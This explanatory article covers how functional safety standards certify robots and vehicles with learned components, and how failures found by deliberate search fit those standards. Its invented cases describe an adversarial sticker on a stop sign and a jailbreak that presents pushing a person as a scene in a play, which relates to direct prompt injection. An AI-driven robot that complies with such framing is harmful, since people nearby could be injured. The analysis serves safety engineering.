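# Certifying robots and vehicles with learned components against failures found by deliberate search

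## How functional safety certifies a machine

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a machine's control and protection systems working correctly. It covers a light curtain that cuts a robot's power when somebody reaches in, because the protection works only if the sensor, the controller and the power switch all work. A fence around the robot also makes it safer, but falls outside functional safety because it doesn't depend on such a system. Certification is the last step, in which somebody examines the evidence and attests that the machine meets its written safety requirements.

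Functional safety developed around machines whose behaviour engineers specify in advance. Many robots and vehicles now also contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than written rules. The usual example is a camera system that recognises pedestrians. Such a component can behave dangerously on particular inputs even when nothing in it is broken, and people who search for those inputs often find them. A certifier's options for responding depend on what the certification covered.

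### Hazards, safety functions and faults

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a robot arm moving at speed near a person. Risk combines how often the harm occurs with how severe it is. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the parent standard of functional safety. Its overview of the standard defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk (IEC, 2022). Some risk always remains, and how much is tolerable depends on a society's values.

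A safety function is an action that reduces a particular risk to a tolerable level. To specify one, engineers use a hazard analysis to determine what it must do and a risk assessment to determine how dependably it must do it. In IEC's example, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, and the function must reduce the risk of a rupture by a factor of 150.

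Safety functions fail because of random hardware faults or systematic faults. Random hardware faults come from physical degradation, such as when a relay contact welds shut or a memory cell stops working. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but the failure rate across thousands of relays is fairly stable. A systematic fault is a mistake in the specification, design, software or maintenance manual. It is present in every copy of the product and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur.

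In the 1970s designers worried mostly about random hardware faults. Britain's Health and Safety Executive later examined 34 control-system incidents in process plants and machinery and identified the stage at which each one's main cause arose. IEC still uses the result to explain why systematic faults need so much attention. Specification accounted for 44 percent of the incidents, design and implementation for 15, installation and commissioning for 6, operation and maintenance for 15, and later changes for 20. Nearly two thirds of the causes therefore arose before the system entered service. The exact shares mean little because the sample is small, with only fifteen incidents in the specification group, but that group's lead is large enough that moderate error would not change its rank.

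### Integrity levels

An integrity level is a grade for how dependable a safety function must be. IEC 61508 has four, called safety integrity levels or SILs. It measures dependability by dangerous failures per hour for functions that work continuously or often, such as steering, and by the probability of failure on demand for functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
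|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 |

The last column is the inverse of the one before it. If an accident would kill someone about once in 10 years without protection, a safety function with a risk reduction factor of 80 reduces that to once in 800 years. A factor of 80 falls in the SIL 1 band. In continuous use, SIL 3 means an average of one dangerous failure every 10 million to 100 million hours. A thousand machines at that level, running day and night for a year, would together average less than one dangerous failure.

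For hardware, engineers calculate the figure by looking up or estimating the dangerous-failure rate of each part in the chain and adding the rates. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)*, a guide from a maker of industrial controls, explains this method. A sensor at 3 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, a controller at 1 × 10⁻⁸ and a brake at 4 × 10⁻⁸ add up to 8 × 10⁻⁸, just inside SIL 3.

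Other industries have adapted the scheme. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, derives from IEC 61508, and its current edition has twelve parts, according to itemis' *ISO 26262 (Functional Safety for Road Vehicles)*, a software vendor's glossary. Its grades are automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from ASIL A (lowest) to ASIL D (highest). A recent standard for steer-by-wire, in which no mechanical shaft links the steering wheel to the road wheels, has five safety goals graded ASIL D or ASIL B, according to iTeh Standards' *May 2026* (2026). The usual standard for the control systems of machinery, including industrial robots, is ISO 13849, which uses performance levels from PL a (lowest) to PL e (highest). PL e covers the same range of dangerous failure rates per hour as SIL 3.

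Failure rates suit hardware much better than software, which does not wear out. Given the same inputs and internal state, a program normally does the same thing, so a bug causes a failure only when particular circumstances arise, and does so every time they do. How often they arise depends on the operational profile, which is how likely different inputs and situations are in actual use. Moving a robot to a new warehouse changes the profile, and therefore the failure rate, even if the code stays the same. Measuring the rate directly is also impractical at the higher safety integrity levels, since testers would wait about 10 million hours on average to see one failure at the highest rate SIL 3 allows.

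IEC therefore set requirements for the development process. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the edition now in force, acknowledges that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, but it allows a developer who has met all the requirements to treat the target failure rate as achieved. The requirements govern how people specify, design, code, review and test, and they get stricter as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises. *Concepts and Requirements*, a set of teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, adds that hardware, software and systematic integrity must each reach a level before anyone may claim it. The figure attached to a SIL 3 controller therefore combines a calculated hardware failure rate with a judgement, based on industrial experience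 rather than measurement, that careful work keeps design mistakes rare.

### The usual evidence

Much of the software evidence consists of tests that engineers derive from requirements, with at least one test for each safety requirement. A traceability record links requirements, design, code and results, so an assessor can find untested requirements and code that no requirement calls for. Testers start with single modules, then test combinations of modules, and finally validate the whole system against its safety requirements. IEC (2025) keeps these stages in its draft of the next software part, and IEC has since added requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change.

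Code coverage measures how much of the program those tests have exercised. Statement coverage is the share of program statements that ran at least once. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes, yes and no, that occurred. Modified condition/decision coverage, which ISO highly recommends at ASIL D, is stricter and requires testers to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. Low coverage reveals untested code or code without a corresponding requirement.

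In fault injection, testers deliberately cut a sensor wire, flip a bit in memory or delay a message, then check that the machine detects the fault and reaches a safe state in time. The results support an estimate of diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous faults that the system's own checks catch. Engineers then use that estimate to update the hardware calculation.

### An emergency brake, from hazard analysis to certificate

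Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when radar and camera data indicate an imminent collision. It can hurt people by failing to brake or by braking unnecessarily. Under ISO 26262, the developer begins with a hazard analysis and risk assessment, rating each hazardous situation by how severe the injuries would be (S1 to S3), how much of its operating time a vehicle spends in such a situation (E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for the people involved to avert the harm (C1 to C3).

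Ratings vary between makers, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose a car brakes hard for no reason on a motorway with a lorry close behind. People may die (S3), cars spend a few percent of their time with someone that close behind them (E3), and most lorry drivers could not react in time (C3), which together give ASIL C. The rating depends heavily on the traffic estimate, since a team that thought close following more common would choose E4 and arrive at ASIL D. Failure to brake automatically usually gets a lower rating, because the driver is still responsible for braking and has lost only a backup.

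The team then writes a safety goal that the car must not brake hard when nothing is in its path. It derives requirements for the parts from this goal. The computer may command hard braking only if radar and camera agree. The brake controller must cut off any automatic command that lasts too long. After a detected fault, the function must switch itself off and light a warning lamp. ASIL C allows random hardware faults to violate the goal less than once in 10 million hours. Programmers use the methods that ISO recommends for this grade, and testers check every requirement and measure branch coverage. The testers also unplug the radar, corrupt messages to the brake controller and time the shutdown. On a test track, they drive prototypes at dummy cars, and also between parked cars and over steel plates, neither of which should set off the brakes.

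All of this goes into an assurance case, often called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The draft of the next edition of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2025) describes such a case as one way to demonstrate conformity and calls for its arguments to be "clear, comprehensive and defensible". An assessor from outside the project reads the case, samples the evidence and raises objections. Once the developer has answered them, the assessor recommends acceptance. If the assessor works for a certification body, that body can issue a certificate naming the product and version, the standard, the integrity level and the conditions of use.

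### Harm without a fault

Some months later the same car brakes hard under a motorway bridge at sunset. The radar has returned a strong echo from the bridge's steelwork, and the image classifier has labelled the bridge's shadow as a stationary vehicle. The radar and camera results match, the controller carries out a valid command, and the diagnostic checks find no fault because there is none. The assurance case can also be free of errors, because ISO wrote the 26262 series on the assumption that the intended function is safe and that danger comes from departures from it.

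ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses a subject engineers call SOTIF: systems that sense their surroundings can behave hazardously even when they have none of the faults ISO 26262 addresses. The causes it lists include failure to perceive the environment correctly and lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, both of which it describes as particularly relevant to machine learning.

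The central term is functional insufficiency, a limit of the specification or of performance that can cause harm even though nothing is broken. The shadow incident shows a limit of performance, since the developers wanted the classifier to tell shadows from cars and it sometimes failed. A limit of specification would be a list of obstacles that left out a horse and rider because nobody had thought of them. A triggering condition is a circumstance in the world that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. In the shadow incident, it was the low sun together with the bridge. Harm would also require a vehicle close behind whose driver could not stop in time.

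An accident can depend on more than one triggering condition. ISO (2022) gives the example of a motorway assistant that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, with a camera to check that the driver is paying attention. One triggering condition makes the assistant steer along a wrong path. A second makes the camera miss that the driver has looked away. Somebody gets hurt only if both occur while the driver is inattentive, which is one reason such accidents are rare and ordinary testing seldom reproduces them.

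The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The numbers below follow *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025), and the examples continue with the brake.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a stationary car ahead in clear weather | Area 2: the bridge at sunset, once a test driver has reported it |
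| **Unknown** | Area 4: odd situations that nobody has considered and that the car handles well | Area 3: the bridge at sunset, before anyone has come across it |

The developer must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios (area 2) and unknown ones (area 3). Remedies for a known scenario can include better sensors, a changed algorithm, restricting the function or handing control to the driver. To find unknown scenarios, ISO suggests long-term road testing, test tracks and simulation, followed by monitoring vehicles in the field. Once a scenario is discovered, it moves from area 3 to area 2, and once it is successfully remedied, it moves to area 1. The same scenario can be in area 3 for one manufacturer and area 2 for another, because the classification depends on what each manufacturer knows.

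Nobody can list everything in area 3, so the developer also needs a criterion for when the remaining risk is acceptable. The criterion may be a number, such as the rate ISO mentions of one accident per so many kilometres, taken from traffic statistics. It may also be a comparison. For instance, an incorrect steering input from a lane-keeping system could count as acceptable if it disturbs the car no more than a gust of crosswind that drivers already cope with.

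Both kinds of criterion depend on where and how people use the machine. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the developers intend the system to work. For a delivery robot, these might be dry pavements in daylight at walking pace. The operational profile gives the probabilities of conditions within the ODD. A developer who cannot fix the sunset problem can exclude low sun from the ODD, provided the vehicle can recognise low sun.

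Patel and colleagues name two weaknesses in learned components that produce functional insufficiencies. A system may lack generalisation, reacting unpredictably to new events, or lack robustness, treating similar inputs inconsistently. In *Embodied AI in Action*, a white paper from an industry panel at the SAE World Congress, Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) note that end-to-end designs, in which one network handles everything from sensor to motor, are harder to interpret and so need more validation and testing after development. One such design is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. An engineer can write a requirement for a pedestrian detector because it outputs whether a pedestrian is present, but a VLA told to clear a table may output only arm movements, with no intermediate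 result to check.

ISO 21448 applies to series-production road vehicles, so robots are outside its scope, though a robot maker can still use its method. The standard also excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers, and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. AI-specific standards such as ISO/PAS 8800 supplement ISO 21448.

### Who certifies

The organisations that write the standards do not issue the certificates. IEC states that it does not attest conformity and leaves this to independent bodies. The maker, a public authority or a private certifier can attest that a product conforms, and one product may have attestations from all three.

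Car makers in the United States certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the regulator tests samples and orders recalls afterwards. Most makers of industrial machinery in the European Union also sign their own declaration of conformity. The European Union and Japan use type approval for cars, which means that a maker can sell a new model only after a government authority has inspected the maker's documents and had examples of the model tested.

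Independent bodies such as TÜV SÜD and UL assess products under contract. *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), an article by the consultancy Gofore, notes that people often use "safety certification" to mean this third-party assessment. It also notes that IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive, so meeting the standard does not by itself create a legal presumption of conformity. The standard still matters because regulators treat international standards as accepted good practice and buyers ask for the certificate. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive*, Matthew Graham of the chip-design software company Cadence says that makers of autonomous robots and vehicles have to prove to such an assessor that they have suitably verified the system.

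The higher the stakes, the more independent the assessor must be. For the lowest levels, another person in the same company may be enough, while SIL 4 requires a separate organisation. The third edition of IEC 61508 will set minimum degrees of independence for verification, validation, audit and assessment. Voting on its first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026). The 61508 Association, a British industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date on its *Standards Development* page.

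## What an adversarially discovered failure is

An adversarially discovered failure is a dangerous behaviour triggered by an input that a person or program found by trying to make the system fail. For example, an engineer who suspects that a car's camera struggles with low sun might drive a prototype west at sunset and watch it miss a parked van. A program might find a failure by altering a simulated street thousands of times and keeping each change that brings the car closer to a crash. If a colleague met the same sunset failure by chance on the way home, it would not count as adversarially discovered, because the colleague was not trying to make the car fail.

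The term "adversarially discovered failure" describes only how people found the failure, not what caused it or whether it takes an attacker to make it happen again. A certifier has to establish both, because the cause determines which remedy will work and the chance of recurrence determines how urgent the remedy is.

The behaviour must also be dangerous. ISO 21448 distinguishes an output insufficiency, which is a wrong result from one element such as an image classifier, from hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. If a classifier reads a stop sign as a speed limit, the car may still stop because its map shows a junction. Until tests show that the car drives on, the classifier has only what the standard calls a potential functional insufficiency.

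Researchers more often speak of adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ slightly from ones the network handles correctly but get different answers. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, write the usual condition as ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where x is the original image, x′ is the altered image and ε is the largest change allowed. Under one common way of measuring distance, this means no pixel may change by more than ε. Many adversarial examples endanger nobody, such as one that makes a photo-sorting program mistake a cat for a dog. A search can also find dangerous inputs that are not close to anything the network handles correctly, such as a lorry of an unfamiliar shape.

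### What can cause one

A random hardware fault is unlikely to be the cause of an adversarially discovered failure. Engineers can usually rule one out by giving the same input to a second unit, because a damaged memory cell affects only one machine, while every copy of a robot carries the same trained network and tends to make the same mistake.

When a search makes a learned component fail, the usual cause is a functional insufficiency, such as a network's inability to tell a white trailer from a bright sky. The input that the search found is a triggering condition. A search may also expose a systematic fault, such as a line of code that swaps the red and blue channels of the camera image, which a programmer can correct. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but keeps the two apart because engineers need different measures against them.

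Misuse can also be part of the trigger. ISO defines misuse as use in a way the maker did not intend, excluding deliberate alterations to the system and any use meant to cause harm. If a driver switches on a motorway assistant in a town and the car ignores a stop sign, the driver has misused the assistant in a foreseeable way. A tester who imitates that driver to provoke a failure discovers the failure adversarially, even though any careless owner could repeat it.

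A failure can exist without a cyberattack. ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), defines an attack as a set of deliberate actions to realise a threat scenario, so a manufacturer's own tester who searches for failures is not carrying out an attack. The standard defines a weakness as a defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour, and a vulnerability as a weakness that can form part of an attack. One of its examples of a weakness is a missing requirement, which ISO 21448 would class as an insufficiency of specification. The same property of a network can therefore be a functional insufficiency to a safety engineer and a vulnerability to a security engineer.

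### Five cases

The five cases below are invented. In each, a search found the input and the resulting failure could hurt people, so all five meet the definition. They differ in whether the failure could arise without an adversary and whether it lies inside the operational design domain (ODD).

Suppose a prankster prints a patch designed by a program and sticks it to a stop sign, and a car drives past without stopping. Nobody would produce that exact pattern by accident, but graffiti, dirt and snow also cover parts of signs, and some of those marks may have the same effect. Testers won't know how many do until they try the car on signs marked in these ordinary ways. The street and the weather are inside the car's operational design domain (ODD). ISO lets an ODD include spatial, temporal, intrinsic and environmental conditions, none of which concerns intentions, so the patched sign is inside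 the ODD too unless the developer has excluded defaced signs.

A gripper that drops a slightly misshapen mug is a simpler case. A program may have found the failure by varying the curve of a simulated handle, but people also make crooked mugs by hand, so the failure can occur without an adversary. The mug is inside the ODD of any robot intended to handle household crockery. The danger depends on the mug's contents and where it falls, since hot tea can injure a toddler nearby but an empty mug landing on carpet is probably harmless.

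Suppose a kitchen robot that runs on a vision-language-action model safely obeys the instruction "put the knife in the drawer". A tester tries hundreds of paraphrases and finds that, when told to "pop the knife away in the drawer", the robot swings the blade through the space where a person is standing. Any user might phrase the request this way. If the developer accepts free-form speech as input, both wordings are inside the operational design domain. A developer who accepts only a fixed list of commands has excluded the second wording, and can have the robot check each command against the list before it moves.

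Developers may also train a robot to refuse some commands, such as an order to push a person over. A user could still get the robot to comply by writing a long prompt that presents the push as a scene in a play. An innocent user is unlikely to write the whole prompt, although a drama group might write something similar. The room, the lighting and the language are inside the ODD, but the maker never intended this use. ISO calls such a deliberate violation feature abuse, and ISO 21448 excludes it even inside the ODD.

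When the sun is low behind a white trailer, a car can fail to brake because its camera cannot distinguish the trailer from the sky. This can happen without an adversary, and it is within the ODD of a car built for daytime motorway driving unless the developer has excluded low sun. Either a simulator search or a crash could reveal the failure. The cause, triggering condition and remedy would be the same, but the failure would count as adversarially discovered only if the search found it.

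### Failures likely to occur in use

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, proposed the term "operational adversarial example" for a found failure with a relatively high chance of occurring in future use. These failures matter most in ordinary operation, and the reasoning comes from older software. In a 1984 study they cite from the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*, about a third of the bugs in some systems would have taken 5,000 years of normal running to appear. A developer who uses the test budget on such bugs makes the product hardly any more reliable.

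The operational profile gives the probability of each input in use. Zhao and colleagues set a stricter condition than naturalness, which requires only that an input look realistic. A photograph of a camel on a road is natural, but a delivery robot in Oslo will almost never encounter a camel.

Suppose a household robot receives 200 commands a day. If a dangerous wording makes up one command in 10,000, the robot will receive it about every 50 days, and a fleet of 10,000 such robots will receive it 200 times a day. If the wording makes up one command in a trillion, a single robot would receive it about once in 14 million years.

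In practice nobody can estimate the probability of every possible image. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest estimating it for small regions of similar inputs and using naturalness as a stand-in within each region. Testing purely in proportion to the operational profile finds few failures, so they add the gradient of the network's loss, which shows which small changes increase its error fastest. Their procedure has five steps:

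1. Learn the operational profile.
2. Choose starting inputs that are both common in use and likely to be near a failure.
3. Search around them for natural-looking failures.
4. Retrain the network on what the search finds.
5. Measure its reliability, and go back to step 2 if it is still too low.

The paper is a research plan and reports no experiments. It gives no number for "relatively high", so a developer and an assessor could disagree about whether a failure qualifies. The low sun and the reworded command would probably qualify, but whether the mug does depends on what people keep in their kitchens.

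The patch and the refusal-defeating prompt are harder to classify. Zhao and colleagues note that an adversarial example may come from natural disturbances or from an attacker, and they study only the natural ones because attackers' behaviour is hard to express as a probability distribution. The prompt, for example, may have almost no chance of arising until a user posts it on a forum, after which thousands of people may try it within a week.

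### How safety and security engineers rate a failure

Safety engineers working to ISO 26262 rate hazards by severity, exposure and controllability. For the white trailer, they can estimate exposure from the sun's height, the direction of the road and the number of pale lorries, because none of these depends on whether the car is vulnerable. The number of patched signs may well depend on the car's vulnerability, since people are more likely to put up patches that fool cars.

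Security engineers ask how easily an attacker could cause the harm. ISO/SAE 21434 bases risk on attack feasibility and impact, without estimating how often attacks happen. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) describes the procedure, threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Engineers list the assets worth protecting and the threat scenarios that could compromise them, rate the impact, and trace the paths an attacker could take. They rate each path's feasibility from very low to high, combine feasibility and impact into a risk value from 1 to 5, and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. Impact is rated from negligible to severe on criteria that come from ISO 26262, according to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026), so safety and security engineers largely agree on how bad an outcome is, though they judge its likelihood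 differently.

ISO/SAE 21434 gives three examples of how to rate the feasibility of an attack but does not prescribe one. The most detailed adds up scores for the time, expertise, product knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment an attack requires. For the patch, the first attacker might need weeks of work, skill in machine learning and access to a similar network. Later attackers would need only the published pattern, a colour printer and a few minutes beside an unguarded sign, so the feasibility rating should rise sharply once the pattern is published.

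Another of the three methods is based only on whether the attacker works over a network, from an adjacent system, locally or through physical access, so the printer and the published pattern don't affect the result. It also fits the patch badly, because the attacker handles a sign and never touches the car.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, applied both security and safety analysis to the camera perception of a highly automated car, covering five limitations of neural networks, including poor generalisation and poor robustness. In the security analysis, they considered a sticker that makes the network detect an empty road where there is a vehicle. They rated the attack's impact and risk high, and its feasibility medium because the attacker must get close. In the safety analysis, they listed misclassification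 of crafted inputs as a hazard and gave it the worst controllability rating, because a car at SAE Level 4 or above has no driver to fall back on.

These ratings are the authors' judgements about a generic system, and one of them shows how easy it is to confuse exposure with attack feasibility. They rated attack feasibility medium for an unfamiliar object that makes the network fail, because the input is rare. Rarity is a reason to rate exposure low, but it has little bearing on how hard it would be for an attacker to put the object on the road.

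### Cases without a clear owner

| Case | Exposure | Attack feasibility | Who should handle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on a stop sign | Measurable for accidental damage, not for deliberate patches | High once the pattern is public | Disputed |
| Misshapen mug | Measurable from a sample of mugs | Easy to arrange, with little to gain | Safety |
| Reworded command | Measurable from records of real commands | High, since anyone can speak to the robot | Safety, with a competing claim from security |
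| Refusal-defeating prompt | No stable estimate | High once the prompt is public | Unclear if the user owns the robot |
| Low sun and white trailer | Measurable from sun and traffic data | Low, since the attacker needs a lorry and the right evening | Safety |

The patched stop sign is in dispute partly because it fits three categories in ISO 21448's table, which assigns causes of hazardous events to different standards. The table assigns attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. It assigns functional insufficiencies of AI algorithms to ISO 21448 itself, along with effects of the vehicle's surroundings, including passive infrastructure.

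Whether the patch is a cybersecurity matter under ISO/SAE 21434 depends on what the developer counts as an asset, because a threat scenario has to compromise a property of an asset, such as its integrity. A developer could also argue that the patch compromises nothing, since the camera captured the patched sign accurately and nobody tampered with the car. Pavlitska and colleagues instead treat the network's outputs as an asset whose integrity needs protection. That seems the more sensible reading, but a developer has to adopt it deliberately.

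ISO/SAE 21434 applies to series-production road vehicles, not robots. A broader European standard is being prepared, and in May 2026 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent the draft, prEN 18282 *Artificial intelligence*, to their members for comment. It covers the cybersecurity of AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and would support the Act's cybersecurity requirements. Its scope includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use adversarial examples. It also has a clause on adversarial testing, including what testers should assume an attacker knows.

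The definitions in the CEN-CENELEC draft are inconsistent about whether an attacker must be involved. CEN-CENELEC define an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that causes "significantly different and unwanted behaviour". That definition doesn't mention an attacker, so it covers harmless rewording, such as a cook phrasing a request differently. But they define cybersecurity for AI systems as resilience against malicious third parties, which excludes the cook. Similarly, the main text of the entry for "model flaw" describes a weakness that is exploited, while a note adds that such flaws exist independently of external attacks.

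The refusal-defeating prompt exposes a different gap. It matches the draft's description of direct prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the system crafted instructions to make it act contrary to its intended use. If a stranger shouts the prompt through a window, the case clearly belongs to the security team. If the robot's owner types it out of curiosity, the security team may not take the case, because the owner is neither a third party nor obviously malicious. A safety team that borrows ISO 21448 can also set it aside as feature abuse, even though a visitor in the same room could get hurt.

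### Whether adversarial examples belong to security alone

The best argument for treating adversarial examples as a matter for security alone is that an attacker looks for the worst input instead of drawing one at random, so an exposure rating for crafted inputs would be a guess. Attackers also adapt, and ISO/SAE 21434 provides for this with continued monitoring, incident response and renewed analysis when attack techniques evolve. A hazard analysis for low sun doesn't have to plan for adaptation. Yan and Yin describe adversarial attacks as a significant security threat, with a maliciously altered traffic sign as one example, but they don't treat them as a matter for security alone. Their survey also relates adversarial examples to ISO 21448.

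The opposing argument is based on the cause of the failure. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that the same sensitivity to small changes produces accidental failures and lets attackers manipulate the network, and they conclude that neither safety nor security analysis fully covers the resulting failures. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also sorts failures by cause, placing malfunctions of an AI system under an adapted ISO 26262 and functional insufficiencies under an extended ISO 21448. A network that misreads a slightly altered sign has the same insufficiency whether a vandal or a hailstorm altered it.

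The remedies also support treating these failures as faults in the perception system. Encryption and access control keep intruders out of a car's computers, but they can't prevent a failure caused by a sticker on a sign. Pavlitska and colleagues recommend adversarial training and greater robustness to physical changes for stickers, and more varied training data and a detector for unusual inputs for unfamiliar objects. The perception system's developers have to make these changes, whichever team reports the problem.

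The argument about probability is sound, but it only justifies having security engineers judge how likely a deliberate attack is. Safety engineers are still responsible for the insufficiency that the attack revealed and for the accidental inputs that might trigger it. ISO/SAE 21434 partly supports joint work by requiring organisations to set up communication between cybersecurity and related disciplines, including functional safety. Its examples of what the teams might exchange include threat scenarios and hazards.

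Without that exchange, the security and safety teams can both fail to follow up on a finding. For example, a patch might make a car brake briefly at a road sign. The security team judges the impact moderate and the attack very difficult, and assigns it risk value 1. At that value, ISO/SAE 21434 lets the developer omit the standard's requirements for product development and validation, although the developer must still treat the risk in some way. The safety team has already excluded the patch as a cybersecurity threat. Neither team then has a reason to check whether mud on the sign has the same effect.

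## Why conventional tests miss these failures

A car or robot can pass every test that its functional safety standard requires and still fail on an input that a search finds later. The usual explanation is that conventional evidence measures other things. Tests check written requirements, and each test case represents many similar inputs. Code coverage measures how much of the program ran, fault injection shows how the machine behaves when parts fail, and hardware failure rates describe parts that wear out. All five points are largely right, but there is a reasonable objection to each, and some of the objections weaken the explanation.

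### Tests need a requirement to check

Engineers derive tests from requirements, so the tests miss whatever the requirements leave out. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines how well the road-vehicle standard fits machine learning. The standard assumes that engineers specify a component's behaviour completely, refine the specification in stages and check each stage against the one before, but nobody has a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian.

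*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) shows why it is hard to write a specification for recognizing pedestrians. A standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is almost certainly a pedestrian, but that rule leaves out a person in a wheelchair. An object more than 8 feet tall is almost certainly not a pedestrian, but most shorter objects are not pedestrians either. The rule about limbs also relies on words such as "leg" and "head", which are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian" is. Developers therefore train a network on labelled examples, but these cannot replace a specification, which covers every possible input.

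Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much of ISO 26262 depends on having a specification. They scored its verification and testing methods, giving more weight to those that ISO recommends more strongly. Without a specification, 52 percent of the testing methods remained usable. With a specification but a network that nobody could interpret, 97 percent remained usable. The scores depend on their judgement of each method, but for testing, a missing specification is a much bigger obstacle than an opaque network. Opacity mainly affects verification methods such as code inspection, and only 26 percent of the verification methods remained usable with an opaque network.

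A developer can often write a more cautious requirement that is easier to specify. For example, "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" covers every pedestrian in range, and engineers can meet it with radar, lidar and ordinary programming. This works for a slow robot that stops for everything, but not for a car on a fast road, which has to brake for a child and ignore a drifting plastic bag.

Developers can also set a performance target. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, uses a stop-sign detector as an example. The detector must find the sign in 95 percent of the camera frames taken within 80 metres of it, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. Testers can check both targets against labelled images without defining a stop sign. But a 95 percent target doesn't limit which errors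 the detector can make. If it missed one sign in a thousand in every frame showing that sign, its average would fall by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The missed sign could easily be one with an adversarial patch, and the detector would still pass.

### Similar inputs can get different answers

Testers cannot try every input, so they divide the inputs into equivalence classes, whose members the software should treat alike, and test one or a few from each. They also test boundary values, which lie at the edges of the classes. Suppose a program must brake for any obstacle closer than 10 metres. Obstacles at 4 and 6 metres normally trigger the same path through the code, so a test of one is good evidence about the other. Tests at 9.9 and 10.1 metres check that the programmer put the limit in the right place.

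The inference is much weaker for a trained network. Two nearly identical photographs of a pedestrian should get the same label, but adversarial examples show that the network may label them differently. Testing at boundary values has a similar problem, because the tester takes the boundary from the requirement. The network's boundary between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" comes from training, and nobody knows exactly where it lies.

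The number of classes also grows quickly. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. With 43 kinds of sign, there are 74,304 possible combinations, but the example's dataset has only about 52,000 images. Some combinations cannot occur, and the developers in the example merge some kinds of sign and add synthetic images. Even with this many combinations, "minor damage" is a single level, although a network's output may depend on which part of the sign is damaged.

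Ordinary software can break the assumption too, for instance if a programmer has left in a special case for exactly 6 metres. Salay and colleagues say boundary-value analysis applies to learned components unchanged, because it treats the component as a black box. They say the same of error guessing, in which testers use experience to choose inputs likely to fail. ISO/PAS 8800 still tells developers to derive test cases by an appropriate combination of these methods.

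Testers can run the same tests on a network as on a program, but they learn less from each result. Somebody can read a program's code and confirm that it treats a whole class of inputs alike, whereas for a network that evidence has to come from more measurement. In an example from Hawkins, testers add increasing haze to the images until the detector no longer meets its target. The chosen model meets the target up to 0.5 on the haze scale. This is good evidence of average performance in haze, but little evidence of how the detector responds to a sticker. Error guessing comes closest to a failure search, but it depends on what the testers think of.

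### Code coverage does not describe the weights

The code that runs a typical neural network multiplies numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function, layer after layer. It runs nearly the same instructions for every image, so processing a single photograph of an empty road can execute almost every statement. The weights, which are data rather than code, determine what the network recognises, so a well-trained network and a useless one can run identical code and get the same code coverage.

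In slides on assessing neural networks, the certification company exida (2025) lists code coverage and statement and branch testing among the techniques that do not directly apply to typical AI models. In an ordinary program, coverage helps to expose code that no requirement calls for. Unwanted behavior in a network, such as treating shadows as vehicles, is spread over many weights, so there is no separate line of code for coverage to expose.

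Researchers have proposed substitutes, including neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate, and a version of modified condition/decision coverage for networks. Salay and Czarnecki suggest keeping ISO's coverage requirement and using measures like these to meet it. They may reveal that the tests left part of the network inactive. But activating every neuron once leaves most combinations untested, since even 100 neurons that are each either on or off have about 10³⁰ possible patterns.

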